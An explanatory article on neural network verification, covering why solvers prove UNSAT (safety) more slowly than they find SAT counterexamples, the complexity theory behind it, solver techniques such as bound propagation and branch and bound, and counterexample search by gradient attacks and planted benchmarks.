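# Why proving a neural network safe takes solvers longer than finding a counterexample, and how they check that two networks are equivalent

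## What do SAT and UNSAT mean when a solver checks a neural network?

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a stated set, including untested ones. The programs that do this are called verifiers or solvers, and a solver that finishes gives one of two answers. SAT, short for satisfiable, means that some allowed input breaks the required property, and the solver returns that input as a counterexample. UNSAT, short for unsatisfiable, means that no allowed input breaks it. Most users hope for UNSAT, which usually takes far longer to reach. The same is true when users want to prove that two networks, such as a large one and its compressed copy, behave alike.

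*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea back to a 2001 method for networks with a single hidden layer. Solvers could handle non-trivial networks only from around 2017. The best-known early case was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers explored replacing a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which turned sensor readings into steering advice, with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 MB. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, considered that insufficient for a network, because its inputs vary continuously and a fault can lie between two simulated encounters. Their solver proved several properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Since 2020, an annual competition called VNN-COMP has compared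 solvers on a shared set of problems.

### The network and the property

A feedforward network passes numbers through a series of layers in one direction. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's values by its weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. The usual choice in verification is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. A ReLU is linear on each side of zero, with a kink in between. Without these kinks, the whole network would be a linear function. ReLUs can also express some other operations, such as taking the larger of two values, since max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b, as Liu, Strong and colleagues point out in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019).

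A property is a statement that if the input lies in one set, then the output lies in another. One ACAS Xu property is that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network does not advise "clear of conflict".

For image classifiers, the standard property is local robustness. A network is robust around a correctly classified image x₀ if changing each pixel by at most ε never changes the class, which means that the score of the right class stays above all the other scores. Liu and colleagues allow other ways of measuring the change, but the largest change to any single pixel is a common choice because it leads to linear constraints. The guarantee is local because it covers only x₀ and the images within that range. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) instead defines robustness as the output vector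 moving by at most some δ, regardless of the class. A network can meet this definition but fail the first if two classes are nearly tied and a tiny change in the scores swaps them.

### The query

A property covers all allowed inputs, but a solver searches for one assignment of values, so the user negates the property. If P(x) means "x is an allowed input" and Q(f(x)) means "the network's output f(x) is acceptable", the property is that P(x) implies Q(f(x)) for every x. The solver then searches for an x such that P(x) holds and Q(f(x)) does not. The network, the set of allowed inputs and the negated property together form a query.

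The solver is given the negation of the property, so SAT means the property is violated and UNSAT means it holds. This confuses newcomers, since "satisfied" sounds like good news, but the convention is standard across the field. VNN-LIB, the field's common query language, has only let users state satisfaction problems, so, as Cordeiro and colleagues note, they have to negate the property by hand. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives the language its first formal semantics and keeps the convention. A query is satisfiable if some choice of inputs makes all its assertions true, and unsatisfiable otherwise. Local robustness requires the right class to outscore every other class, so its negation is a long "or" in which the second class scores at least as high as the right one, or the third does, and so on.

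A SAT answer shows only that the stated property fails, which is not necessarily a defect in the network. One ACAS Xu property was that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples in 35 networks. The fault turned out to be in the property. The networks' behaviour was acceptable because they are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away.

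A small network shows what a query looks like when written out. It has one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden ReLUs, and the output

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − c),

where c is a fixed number. The wanted property is that y stays below 0.3. Each ReLU needs two variables, z for the sum that goes in and a for the value that comes out.

| Part of the query | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Input bounds | −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 |
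| Linear equations, one per neuron | z₁ = x; z₂ = x − c; y = a₁ − a₂ |
| ReLU constraints | a₁ = max(0, z₁); a₂ = max(0, z₂) |
| Negated property | y ≥ 0.3 |

That makes six variables (x, z₁, z₂, a₁, a₂ and y), three equations and two ReLU constraints. Katz and colleagues explain their solver using a network of the same shape. Their version has three more variables, one per equation, which the underlying algorithm needs for bookkeeping.

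Everything in the table except the ReLU row is linear, and linear programming, the standard technique for such constraints, would handle it easily. Each ReLU constraint, however, requires that either z ≥ 0 and a = z, or z < 0 and a = 0. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2022) gives the solver the constraint in exactly that form.

Only x is free among the six variables. Once x has a value, the equations and the ReLUs determine the other five, and computing them is the same as running the network. A counterexample therefore consists only of input values, however many neurons the network has.

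### Solvers and their answers

An SMT solver (satisfiability modulo theories) combines a search over either-or choices with a procedure for arithmetic. General-purpose SMT solvers handle a ReLU as an ordinary logical "or". Reluplex, the solver of Katz and colleagues, has built-in support for ReLUs. It lets a ReLU's input z and output a temporarily violate the ReLU equation, repairs these pairs one at a time, and chooses one of a ReLU's two cases only when repeated repairs fail. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes its successor, Marabou, which stores variable bounds, linear equations and piecewise-linear constraints such as ReLUs separately, so that it can do case analysis on the ReLUs and use linear methods for the rest.

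Mixed-integer solvers replace the either-or by a variable that may only be 0 or 1. With c = 0.4, the sum z₂ in the example lies between −1.4 and 0.6, and the second ReLU becomes four linear inequalities with a switch d:

a₂ ≥ 0, a₂ ≥ z₂, a₂ ≤ 0.6d, a₂ ≤ z₂ + 1.4(1 − d).

Setting d = 1 forces a₂ = z₂, and setting d = 0 forces a₂ = 0. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) uses this encoding, but only gives a switch to unstable ReLUs, whose input can take either sign. If the bounds on z show that it keeps one sign over all allowed inputs, the ReLU is stable and behaves like a linear function, so it needs no switch.

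Bound propagation computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on each neuron, layer by layer, starting from the input bounds. It is fast, but the bounds are often wider than the range the neuron can reach. If the entire output range within these bounds satisfies the property, the network does too. If it does not, the result is inconclusive because the apparent violation may be a false alarm, as Zhang, Bandara and colleagues explain in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025). Solvers then usually use branch and bound, which splits the query into smaller ones and computes new bounds for each.

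One tool often combines several of these techniques. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, uses bound propagation with branch and bound and switches to a mixed-integer formulation for smaller networks, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). Marabou runs bound propagation at every new stage of its search and has an optional mixed-integer mode.

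A solver is sound if it never answers UNSAT when a counterexample exists, and complete if, given enough time, it answers every query. Bound propagation without splitting is sound but incomplete, because it sometimes has to stop at "unknown". An attack program that only searches for counterexamples can establish SAT but never UNSAT. Bunel and colleagues call such programs unsound, which is confusing because every counterexample the programs find may be genuine. Papers use these terms inconsistently, so it helps to check each paper's definitions.

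Soundness is usually conditional, because many solvers treat the network as a function on real numbers, while the deployed network computes with rounded floating-point numbers. The proof that Reluplex is sound applies to exact arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their floating-point implementation does not guarantee soundness. Roy and colleagues address the mismatch by having whoever writes a query declare its numbers as "real", which explicitly allows the solver to ignore rounding.

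Completeness also depends on giving the solver enough time. If the solver times out, it has found neither answer, and the status of the property stays open. This happened to Katz and colleagues with the ACAS Xu property that the network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. Tjeng and colleagues observe that under a time limit a complete solver behaves like an incomplete one, resolving only some of its queries, although a longer limit will let it resolve more. Ladner and colleagues report that in the competition a correct SAT or UNSAT answer earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

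### The same network with two values of c

With c = 0.4, the query in the table is SAT. At x = 1, z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0.6. Both are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged and y = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. This is above 0.3, so the property fails. Running the network once on x = 1 confirms the counterexample, whether the solver found it by a clever search or a lucky guess.

With c = 0.2, the output y rises from 0 to 0.2 and stays there, because beyond x = 0.2 the second ReLU cancels every further increase in the first. No input, including x = 1, gives a y above 0.2, so the query is UNSAT.

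Running the network cannot establish this. Suppose someone tries 2,001 evenly spaced inputs from −1 to 1, in steps of 0.001, and never sees an output above 0.2. Now add three more ReLUs to the network, in the form of the term

1000 × [ReLU(x − 0.5) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5005) + ReLU(x − 0.501)].

This term is zero everywhere except for a spike between 0.5 and 0.501, so the enlarged network gives the same output as the old one on all 2,001 inputs. But at x = 0.5005, the spike adds 0.5 and the output is 0.7. The two networks have identical test results, but only the old one has the property. A finer grid does not help, because a narrower spike can fit between its points.

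A tester could try every input to this toy network, because the common 32-bit format has only about two billion numbers between −1 and 1. This isn't feasible for an ACAS Xu network, because five inputs of this kind allow more than 10⁴⁶ combinations, or for a network that takes images, which has hundreds or thousands of inputs.

Bunel and colleagues stress that for UNSAT the solver must prove that no counterexample can exist, not just report that it found none. The single input x = 1 is enough to prove SAT for c = 0.4, but no finite list of evaluations can prove UNSAT for c = 0.2, so the solver has to reason from the weights about the whole interval at once.

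## Does complexity theory say that UNSAT is harder than SAT?

UNSAT is harder than SAT in one sense. Every SAT answer has short evidence that anyone can check quickly, but if a widely believed conjecture is true, some UNSAT answers have none. Complexity theory does not imply that a solver needs more time to reach UNSAT. In the worst case both answers take equally long, so the longer running times that users see for UNSAT need another explanation.

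### What the theorem states

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no questions by how the effort of answering them grows with the length of the question. The length of a query is the number of digits needed to write down the network and the constraints. "Short" and "fast" mean that the growth is at most polynomial in the length n, like n² or n³, rather than exponential, like 2ⁿ.

The class P contains the questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time. NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of data that makes the answer fast to check. coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has such a certificate. A question is NP-hard if every question in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete question would lead to polynomial-time algorithms for all of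 them, and most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists.

For ReLU networks, deciding whether a query has a counterexample is NP-complete. Deciding whether the property holds is the same question with yes and no swapped, so it is coNP-complete. This result covers linear constraints on inputs and outputs. The long "or" in a robustness query makes no difference, because a user can split it into one query per competing class.

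Katz and colleagues published the claim in 2017 with a proof in the appendix. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), Sälzer and Lange saw no reason to doubt the claim but found errors in both halves of the proof. They repaired both halves and showed that the problem stays hard for very simple networks. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) now presents the result as a standard theorem.

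### Why every SAT answer has a short certificate

The obvious certificate is the counterexample itself, since anyone can run the network on it. Katz and colleagues argued this way, but they did not show that every query with a counterexample has one short enough to serve as a certificate. Inputs are real numbers, and their argument did not rule out a query whose only counterexamples need an astronomical number of digits.

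Sälzer and Lange use the activation pattern as the certificate instead. The pattern has one bit per ReLU, which fixes it as either active (a = z) or inactive (a = 0). Both cases are linear, so the remaining problem is a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. Any solution is a counterexample, and every counterexample makes each ReLU either active or inactive, which gives a pattern whose linear program has a solution.

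This also supplies the missing step, because a linear program with rational coefficients that has an optimal solution has one with polynomially many digits. Sälzer and Lange (2022) conclude in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, the extended version of their paper, that every SAT query has a counterexample of polynomial size, so the original idea works after all.

The network from the previous section, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − c) with x between −1 and 1, has two ReLUs and therefore four patterns. The query is whether some x in this range gives y ≥ 0.3.

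| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Inputs with this pattern | Output | Counterexamples if c = 0.4 | Counterexamples if c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | c ≤ x ≤ 1 | y = c | 0.4 ≤ x ≤ 1 | none |
| active | inactive | 0 ≤ x ≤ c | y = x | 0.3 ≤ x ≤ 0.4 | none |
| inactive | inactive | −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | y = 0 | none | none |
| inactive | active | none | – | none | none |

Either of the first two rows is enough to prove SAT for c = 0.4, but proving UNSAT for c = 0.2 requires all four rows.

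But each single row has a short proof in both cases. In the second row with c = 0.2, the pattern requires x ≤ 0.2 and the negated property requires x ≥ 0.3, which together give the contradiction 0.3 ≤ 0.2. By Farkas' lemma, a classical theorem about linear inequalities, whenever a linear program has no solution, some weighted sum of its constraints is a contradiction, and the weights are the certificate. A network without ReLUs would therefore have short certificates for both SAT and UNSAT, so the asymmetry comes from the number of patterns.

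Sälzer and Lange conclude from this that if the number of ReLUs cannot exceed some fixed k, a solver needs to solve at most 2ᵏ linear programs, so the problem is in P however many inputs and linear neurons the network has. A stable ReLU is always active or always inactive over the inputs being checked, so only unstable ReLUs count towards k.

### How a logical formula becomes a network

To prove that verification is NP-hard, it is enough to translate one known NP-hard problem into verification queries. The usual choice is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to a formula's variables makes every clause true. Each clause joins three literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation.

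Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that the negation of x is 1 − x. If s is the sum of a clause's three literals, Katz and colleagues compute the clause as

1 − ReLU(1 − s).

The ReLU caps the result at 1 when several literals are true. For the clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", the sum is s = x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₃.

| x₁, x₂, x₃ | s | 1 − ReLU(1 − s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
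| 1, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

The first three rows are correct, but the last is a problem because a network accepts fractions, and linear input constraints cannot limit an input to the two values 0 and 1. If every variable is 0.5, then every literal is 0.5, every clause sums to 1.5, and every formula looks true, including contradictory ones.

The network therefore needs a second part that rejects fractions. For each variable, Katz and colleagues added the term ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε), with a very small ε, and required its value to lie between 0 and ε. They meant this to admit only inputs within ε of 0 or 1. But with ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5, both ReLUs give 0, so the input passes. Sälzer and Lange point out that every x between 0 and 1 passes for any ε up to ½. The published construction thus turned every 3-SAT formula into a query whose answer is SAT. Katz and colleagues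 corrected this part in a later version, with a different fix from Sälzer and Lange's.

A term that works is

x − ReLU(2x − 1).

It equals x up to x = ½ and 1 − x after that, so its graph from 0 to 1 is a tent with its peak at ½. On that interval, it is zero only at 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange use the same function with the opposite sign.

Two outputs are enough to combine the parts. Let y₁ be 1 minus the sum of ReLU(1 − s) over all clauses, and let y₂ be the sum of the tents over all variables. The query is SAT if some input has every variable between 0 and 1, y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. No tent is negative on that interval, so if y₂ ≤ 0, every tent is zero and every variable is 0 or 1. On such inputs, each false clause lowers y₁ by at least 1, so y₁ ≥ 1 only if all clauses are true. The query is therefore SAT exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

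The SAT ReLU benchmark in the 2026 competition uses this idea. For a formula with v variables and c clauses (not the c of the small network), Ladner and colleagues describe a network with v inputs, one hidden layer of c + 2v ReLUs and two outputs, with the conditions y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. The construction above has the same size, since each clause takes one ReLU and each tent takes two, because x equals ReLU(x) when x is not negative. The benchmark contains 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable random formulas with 2 to 100 variables and between v and 5v clauses, so the largest possible network has 700 hidden ReLUs. It is meant to catch bugs in solvers. Whoever generates the formulas knows which are satisfiable, and so knows the right answer to every query in advance.

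The problem stays NP-hard even when the networks are restricted further. Sälzer and Lange combine both conditions into a single output, again with one hidden layer and two ReLUs per variable plus one per clause. They also show NP-hardness when all weights and constants are limited to zero, one positive number and one negative number.

Limiting inputs to a tiny perturbation radius doesn't make verification easier in the worst case either. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verifying a network with one hidden layer and one output is coNP-hard over any input set with an interior, however small. The proof starts from networks without additive constants. Scaling down the inputs of such a network scales down its output by the same factor, so an output that is positive anywhere is also positive arbitrarily close to the origin. The proof then shifts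 the origin to a point inside the allowed set.

Sälzer and Lange remark that practical networks easily meet the conditions for NP-hardness, so none of these restrictions separates practical networks from the hard cases. A given trained network may still be easy to verify, since the proofs use networks built to encode formulas rather than trained ones.

### Certificates and running time

If every UNSAT query had a short certificate that a program could check in polynomial time, a coNP-complete problem would belong to NP, and so NP would equal coNP. Most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ, although nobody has proved it. If they do differ, some UNSAT queries have no such certificate in any format.

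This describes the worst queries. Many UNSAT queries have short certificates, and the certificate for the query with c = 0.2 takes only four lines.

An actual solver also uses one particular kind of proof, which may be much longer than necessary. Solvers that split on ReLUs produce a tree where each branch fixes one ReLU as active or inactive. Katz and colleagues define a proof of UNSAT as a tree whose leaves are all UNSAT, whereas a single SAT leaf is enough to prove SAT. In the format that *PICID* (2025) describes, each leaf carries a vector of weights of the kind that Farkas' lemma provides. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) warn in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* that the number of splits, and so the proof's size, can be exponential in the number of neurons.

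A standard example from integer programming, rewritten for networks, shows how much larger a search tree can be than the shortest proof. The example has 41 inputs between 0 and 1, requires their sum to be 20.5, and uses the tents to force each input to 0 or 1. The query is UNSAT because whole numbers cannot add up to 20.5.

A solver might split on the ReLUs in the tents and use a linear relaxation for those it has not split yet. A relaxation is a simpler set of constraints that allows everything the network can do and possibly more. The usual relaxation lets an unsplit tent be zero for any x between 0 and 1, so inputs that are not yet fixed can take fractional values that make up the required sum. The solver therefore cannot reach a contradiction until it has fixed at least 20 inputs at 0 or at least 20 at 1. Every branch is at least 20 splits deep, so the tree has at least 2²⁰ leaves, or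 more than a million. A solver that can also round (if a sum of whole numbers is at most 20.5, it is at most 20) finishes in a few steps.

A proof tree with a million leaves is not evidence that the query lacks a short proof, because the tree uses only one proof format. The conjecture NP ≠ coNP is about all possible formats.

Running time behaves differently from certificate length because a complete solver is one algorithm that has to give both answers. Suppose an algorithm answered every SAT query of length n within T(n) steps but took much longer on UNSAT queries. Anyone who knew T could add a step counter and have the algorithm answer UNSAT after T(n) steps without a counterexample, since it would have found one by then if one existed. A guaranteed time limit for SAT queries is therefore also a time limit for UNSAT queries, apart from the little time it takes to count steps.

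This trick isn't practical with today's solvers, because their guaranteed time limits are exponential and far longer than anyone waits. A timeout after two minutes doesn't prove that a formula is unsatisfiable. But the argument does rule out worst-case running time as the reason UNSAT is slower.

Individual SAT queries can still be faster than UNSAT ones, because a solver can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample. A naive solver that tries activation patterns in random order must try all N of them when the query is UNSAT. If g patterns contain a counterexample, it stops after (N + 1)/(g + 1) patterns on average. With 20 ReLUs, N is 1,048,576. If g = 1, the average is about 524,000 patterns, so SAT is only about twice as fast as UNSAT. If g = 1,000, the average is about 1,050, so SAT is about a thousand times faster. The time saved by stopping early depends on how common counterexamples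 are and how well the solver chooses where to look, and the theorem doesn't cover either factor.

NP-hardness is a property of the whole verification problem, which includes both deciding that a counterexample exists and deciding that none does. The common explanation that NP-hardness makes UNSAT harder than SAT is therefore misleading. Elboher and colleagues, for example, write that proving UNSAT is more complicated than proving SAT "due to the NP-hardness of DNN verification".

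Elboher and colleagues are discussing the size of proofs, where the asymmetry is real, but the reason is that "does the property hold?" is coNP-complete and NP is conjectured to differ from coNP. Assuming only that P ≠ NP is not enough, because nobody has ruled out that P ≠ NP while NP = coNP. In that case verification would still take more than polynomial time in the worst case, yet every UNSAT answer would have a short certificate.

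### What changes when the network has few inputs

In the 3-SAT construction, each variable in the formula becomes an input to the network, so harder formulas need networks with more inputs. When a network has few inputs, most activation patterns cannot occur.

A network with a single input x and one hidden layer of 20 ReLUs has 2²⁰ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. However, the input to each ReLU is a linear function of x, which crosses zero at most once, so the 20 ReLUs divide the line into at most 21 pieces. Within each piece, the same ReLUs stay active, so a solver that finds the pieces needs at most 21 linear programs.

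With two inputs each ReLU cuts the plane along a line, and with d inputs it cuts the space along a flat surface of dimension d − 1. In general, n ReLUs in one layer create at most

1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k out of n. For a fixed d this grows like nᵈ, which is polynomial in n.

| Inputs | Most regions that 20 ReLUs in one layer can create |
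|---|---|
| 1 | 21 |
| 2 | 211 |
| 3 | 1,351 |
| 5 | 21,700 |
| 10 | 616,666 |
| 20 or more | 1,048,576 |

For one hidden layer and a fixed number of inputs, UNSAT answers have short certificates, as SAT answers do. The certificate lists every region and a contradiction for each, and its length is polynomial. With 20 ReLUs and one input, the list has at most 21 entries.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) extends the count to deeper networks. Its algorithm goes through the hidden layers in order. Inside each region found so far, the next layer's sums are linear functions of the input, so that layer's ReLUs cut the region in the same way. After the last layer, the algorithm solves linear programs in every region. With h hidden layers of at most n ReLUs each, the running time is n^(h·d) times a polynomial in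 the length of the query.

For an ACAS Xu network, this is a large improvement, but it still doesn't guarantee that the method is feasible. The network has five inputs and six layers of 50 ReLUs each. Each layer can cut a region into at most 2,369,936 pieces, which gives an upper limit of about 2 × 10³⁸ regions, compared with about 2 × 10⁹⁰ activation patterns. The true number of regions may be far lower.

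Froese and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm has a running time such as 2ᵈ·n³, in which the number of inputs d affects only a constant factor and not the exponent of n. This holds even for networks with one hidden layer. They prove it by translating a graph problem into a question about a network's output. Each node of the graph has one of k colours, and the problem is to decide whether one can pick a node of each colour so that every two chosen nodes are joined by an edge. The network needs only one input per colour, however large the graph is. For five colours, its output reaches 15 if such a choice exists and never exceeds 14 otherwise.

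The exponential time hypothesis says that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time 2 to the power o(n). If it is true, the exponent in the running time for this graph problem must grow in proportion to k and, through the translation, the exponent for verification must grow in proportion to the number of inputs. Froese and colleagues conclude that simply listing all regions is essentially optimal in the worst case. They also show that settling for a rough answer does not help, because approximating the network's largest output within any constant factor is NP-hard.

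Having few inputs keeps verification tractable only if the network is shallow. Froese and colleagues prove that verification is NP-hard even with a single input if the number of layers can grow. A tent function shows how depth can produce many linear pieces from one input. It rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. If its output goes into a second copy, the result rises and falls twice and has four linear pieces, and each further copy doubles the number of pieces. Twenty copies in a row use 40 ReLUs and produce 1,048,576 pieces, while 40 ReLUs side by side in one layer produce at most 41. The chain is regular enough to be easy to analyse, but a solver that lists its pieces one by one takes time exponential in the number of copies.

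## How do solvers look for a counterexample, and when is one hard to find?

Most solvers first run an attack, which searches for a counterexample, and try to prove the property only if the attack fails. An attack takes little compute, and if it succeeds, the solver can answer SAT and skip the proof. Starting with the proof would waste time on every SAT query, because sound bounds can never rule out a violation that exists. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) note in *SoundnessBench* that solvers often run such an attack as a preliminary check. The clearest example in the 2026 competition is SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal solver that Ladner and colleagues describe. It runs an attack, then bound propagation, and answers "unknown" if neither resolves the query. Another entrant, Agate, runs the attack and the proof in parallel.

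### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs a score that measures how close an input comes to violating the property, with zero or more meaning a counterexample. For local robustness, the score is the highest output of any wrong class minus the output of the right class. PGD then works as follows:

1. Pick a random allowed input and run the network on it. If the score is zero or more, stop.
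2. Compute the gradient, which gives the slope of the score with respect to each input.
3. Move every input by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the score.
4. Project the result back onto the allowed set. For an image, this means resetting any pixel that has moved by more than ε to the nearest permitted value.
5. Run the network again and repeat from step 2. After a fixed number of steps, restart from a new random input.

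(The method is called descent because the usual formulation lowers a loss, which here is the score with its sign reversed.)

The small network from the earlier sections is y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − c) with x between −1 and 1, and the property is that y stays below 0.3. The score is y − 0.3. With c = 0.4 and a step of 0.15, an attack starts at x = 0.1, where the score is −0.2 and the slope is 1. It moves to 0.25, where the score is −0.05, and then finds a counterexample on its second step at 0.4, where the score is 0.1.

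A PGD attack that starts at x = −0.5 can't move, because both ReLUs are inactive there and the slope is zero. Half of all starting points have this problem, so it helps to restart the attack from other random points. The chance that ten random starts all fail is 1 in 1,024.

Each step of the attack takes one forward pass to compute the score and one backward pass to compute all the slopes, however many inputs the network has. A graphics card can process many restarts at the same time. The attack does not need a proof of correctness, because running the network on the final input shows whether it is a counterexample.

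### Samples and candidates from a relaxation

Some solvers look for a counterexample by sampling inputs instead of following the gradient. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes two such solvers. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, runs the network on a fixed number of inputs before it attempts a proof. SobolBox treats the network as a black box and chooses inputs with Sobol sequences, which spread points more evenly than random draws. It then refines the most promising points with numerical optimisers, because its developer expects violations to lie near the extremes of the output.

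Random sampling works well if counterexamples are common or the network has few inputs. Suppose the counterexamples fill a box that spans a tenth of each input's allowed range. On average, one sample in 100 lands in the box if the network has two inputs, but only one in 10²⁵ does if it has 25.

A solver also gets candidates from failed proofs. When the bounds are too loose to prove the property, the solver can find the point where the relaxation violates the property most and run the real network on that point's input. In the small network, the usual relaxation lets the first ReLU's output rise to (x + 1)/2, the straight line between its values at x = −1 and x = 1. For c = 0.4, the relaxed output peaks at 0.7 when x = 0.4. The real output there is 0.4, so the candidate is a counterexample.

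For c = 0.2, the relaxed output peaks at 0.6 when x = 0.2, but the real output there is only 0.2. The candidate is spurious, so the solver has to split the query and bound each part.

### Which subproblem to open first

On a SAT query, the first real counterexample ends the search, so it matters in which order the solver opens the subproblems that splitting produces. Zhang and colleagues point out that classic branch and bound takes subproblems in the order in which they were created. Their solver, Oliva, opens the most suspicious one first. It scores each unresolved subproblem by

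λ · depth/K + (1 − λ) · p/p_min.

Here depth is the number of splits so far, K is the number of ReLUs in the network, p is the subproblem's bound and p_min is the lowest bound. A negative p means the relaxation still allows a violation, so a very negative p raises the score. Greater depth also raises it, because each split removes some of the approximation, and an apparent violation that remains after many splits is more likely to be real. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 0.5.

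In the worked example, the first split gives two subproblems with bounds of −2 and −1.8. Both have the same depth, so Oliva uses the bounds to choose between them. It splits the one with −2 and finds a counterexample in one of the two parts. By then it has bounded five subproblems, while the classic order needs seven.

The greedy version always follows this score. A second version is based on simulated annealing, an optimisation method that explores almost at random at first and gradually becomes greedy. With probability exp(−gap/T), it chooses between two branches at random, where the gap is the difference between their scores and T starts at about 1 and shrinks by 1% per round. For a gap of 0.05, that probability is about 95% at the start and 0.05% after 500 rounds.

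Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on 690 robustness queries, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. The greedy version solved 539 and the annealing version 510, compared with 276 for a baseline that uses the same bounds and the same rule for choosing which ReLU to split. α,β-CROWN solved 307, but this comparison is less informative because α,β-CROWN is built to use a graphics card, and Zhang and colleagues mention none in their eight-core test machine.

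The gain came from SAT queries. On UNSAT queries, both versions took about as long as the baseline, because a solver must close every branch of an UNSAT tree, whatever the order. The score is only a guess, and it can slow the solver down. Over all queries, the greedy version's median speed-up was 2.2 times and its best was 81 times, but in the worst case it took about 50 times as long as the baseline.

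*Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents ABONN, a forerunner of Oliva that explores the tree in a different order. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a form of guided trial and error. Zhang and colleagues compared ABONN with the annealing version on 34 SAT queries. On many of the harder ones, ABONN found no counterexample but the annealing version did, partly because it was run several times with different random seeds.

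Eager falsification, a method by Guo and colleagues, tries the wrong classes one at a time, starting with those most similar to the right one. For a picture of a cat, it would make sense to try "dog" before "lorry".

### Where attacks fail

Attacks fail most obviously when counterexamples are rare. In the first section's small network with c = 0.2 and an added narrow spike, the output exceeds 0.3 only inside an interval 0.0008 wide. The spike is 0.001 wide, and outside it the gradient either vanishes or leads up to the plateau at y = 0.2. If PGD takes small steps, it has to start inside the spike, and each random start has a 1 in 2,000 chance of doing so. A thousand restarts miss the spike about 61% of the time. Adding more steps to each restart doesn't help, because PGD stops moving once it reaches the plateau.

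Following the gradient can also leave an attack stuck at a point that is not a counterexample. The networks that encode 3-SAT formulas, described in the previous section, have one output that drops by 1 for every false clause and another that penalises every variable that is not exactly 0 or 1. An attack might try to reduce the sum of the two violations. Suppose it has reached an assignment of zeros and ones in which only one clause is false, so the sum is 1. Moving one of that clause's literals from 0 to a small number t reduces the clause's violation by t but raises the penalty for non-integer values by t. The other clauses are already true, so no change can reduce their violation. No small step lowers the sum, so the attack cannot make progress.

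Counterexamples are even harder to find in discrete networks. The traffic-sign benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe has 45 queries on three binarised networks, in which layers use the sign function to turn numbers into +1 or −1. The slope of that function is zero everywhere except at the jump, so an attacker can't use an exact gradient to choose which pixels to change. The attacker can compute slopes using a smooth function in place of the sign function, but those are the slopes of a different network.

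### Counterexamples planted in SoundnessBench

When every attack on an ordinary query fails, nobody knows whether a counterexample exists. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained networks to have counterexamples they had chosen in advance, so a solver that answers UNSAT on a query with one of those counterexamples is wrong.

One benchmark has 26 small networks with 10, 25 or 75 inputs and two classes, with ten counterexamples planted in each network. Each counterexample lies near a corner of the box of allowed inputs, with every input moved by at least 98% of the permitted amount. A box with 25 inputs has more than 33.5 million corners.

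The training combines two conflicting goals. One part of the loss pushes the network to misclassify the planted inputs, but only until the wrong class leads by 0.01, because a larger lead makes the counterexample easier for an attack to find. The other part is adversarial training, in which PGD attacks the network every round and the training corrects the network on the inputs that the attack found. These corrections tended to undo earlier ones, so Zhou and colleagues kept training on the attacks from the last 300 rounds. In a test on one architecture, networks trained without the 0.01 cap on the lead kept at most 1.2 of their ten counterexamples hidden on average, and networks trained only on the latest attack kept none hidden.

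Zhou and colleagues then attacked the finished networks with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, or five million inputs per query. They also used AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. All 260 planted inputs were genuine counterexamples, and the researchers kept 206 of the queries. They dropped 52 because an attack found a counterexample and two because the network already misclassified the unperturbed input.

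The hidden counterexamples are very close to correctly classified inputs. In two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined, changing each input by an average of at most 0.00026 in one and 0.00073 in the other was enough to restore the correct class. The permitted changes were 0.5 and 0.2, respectively.
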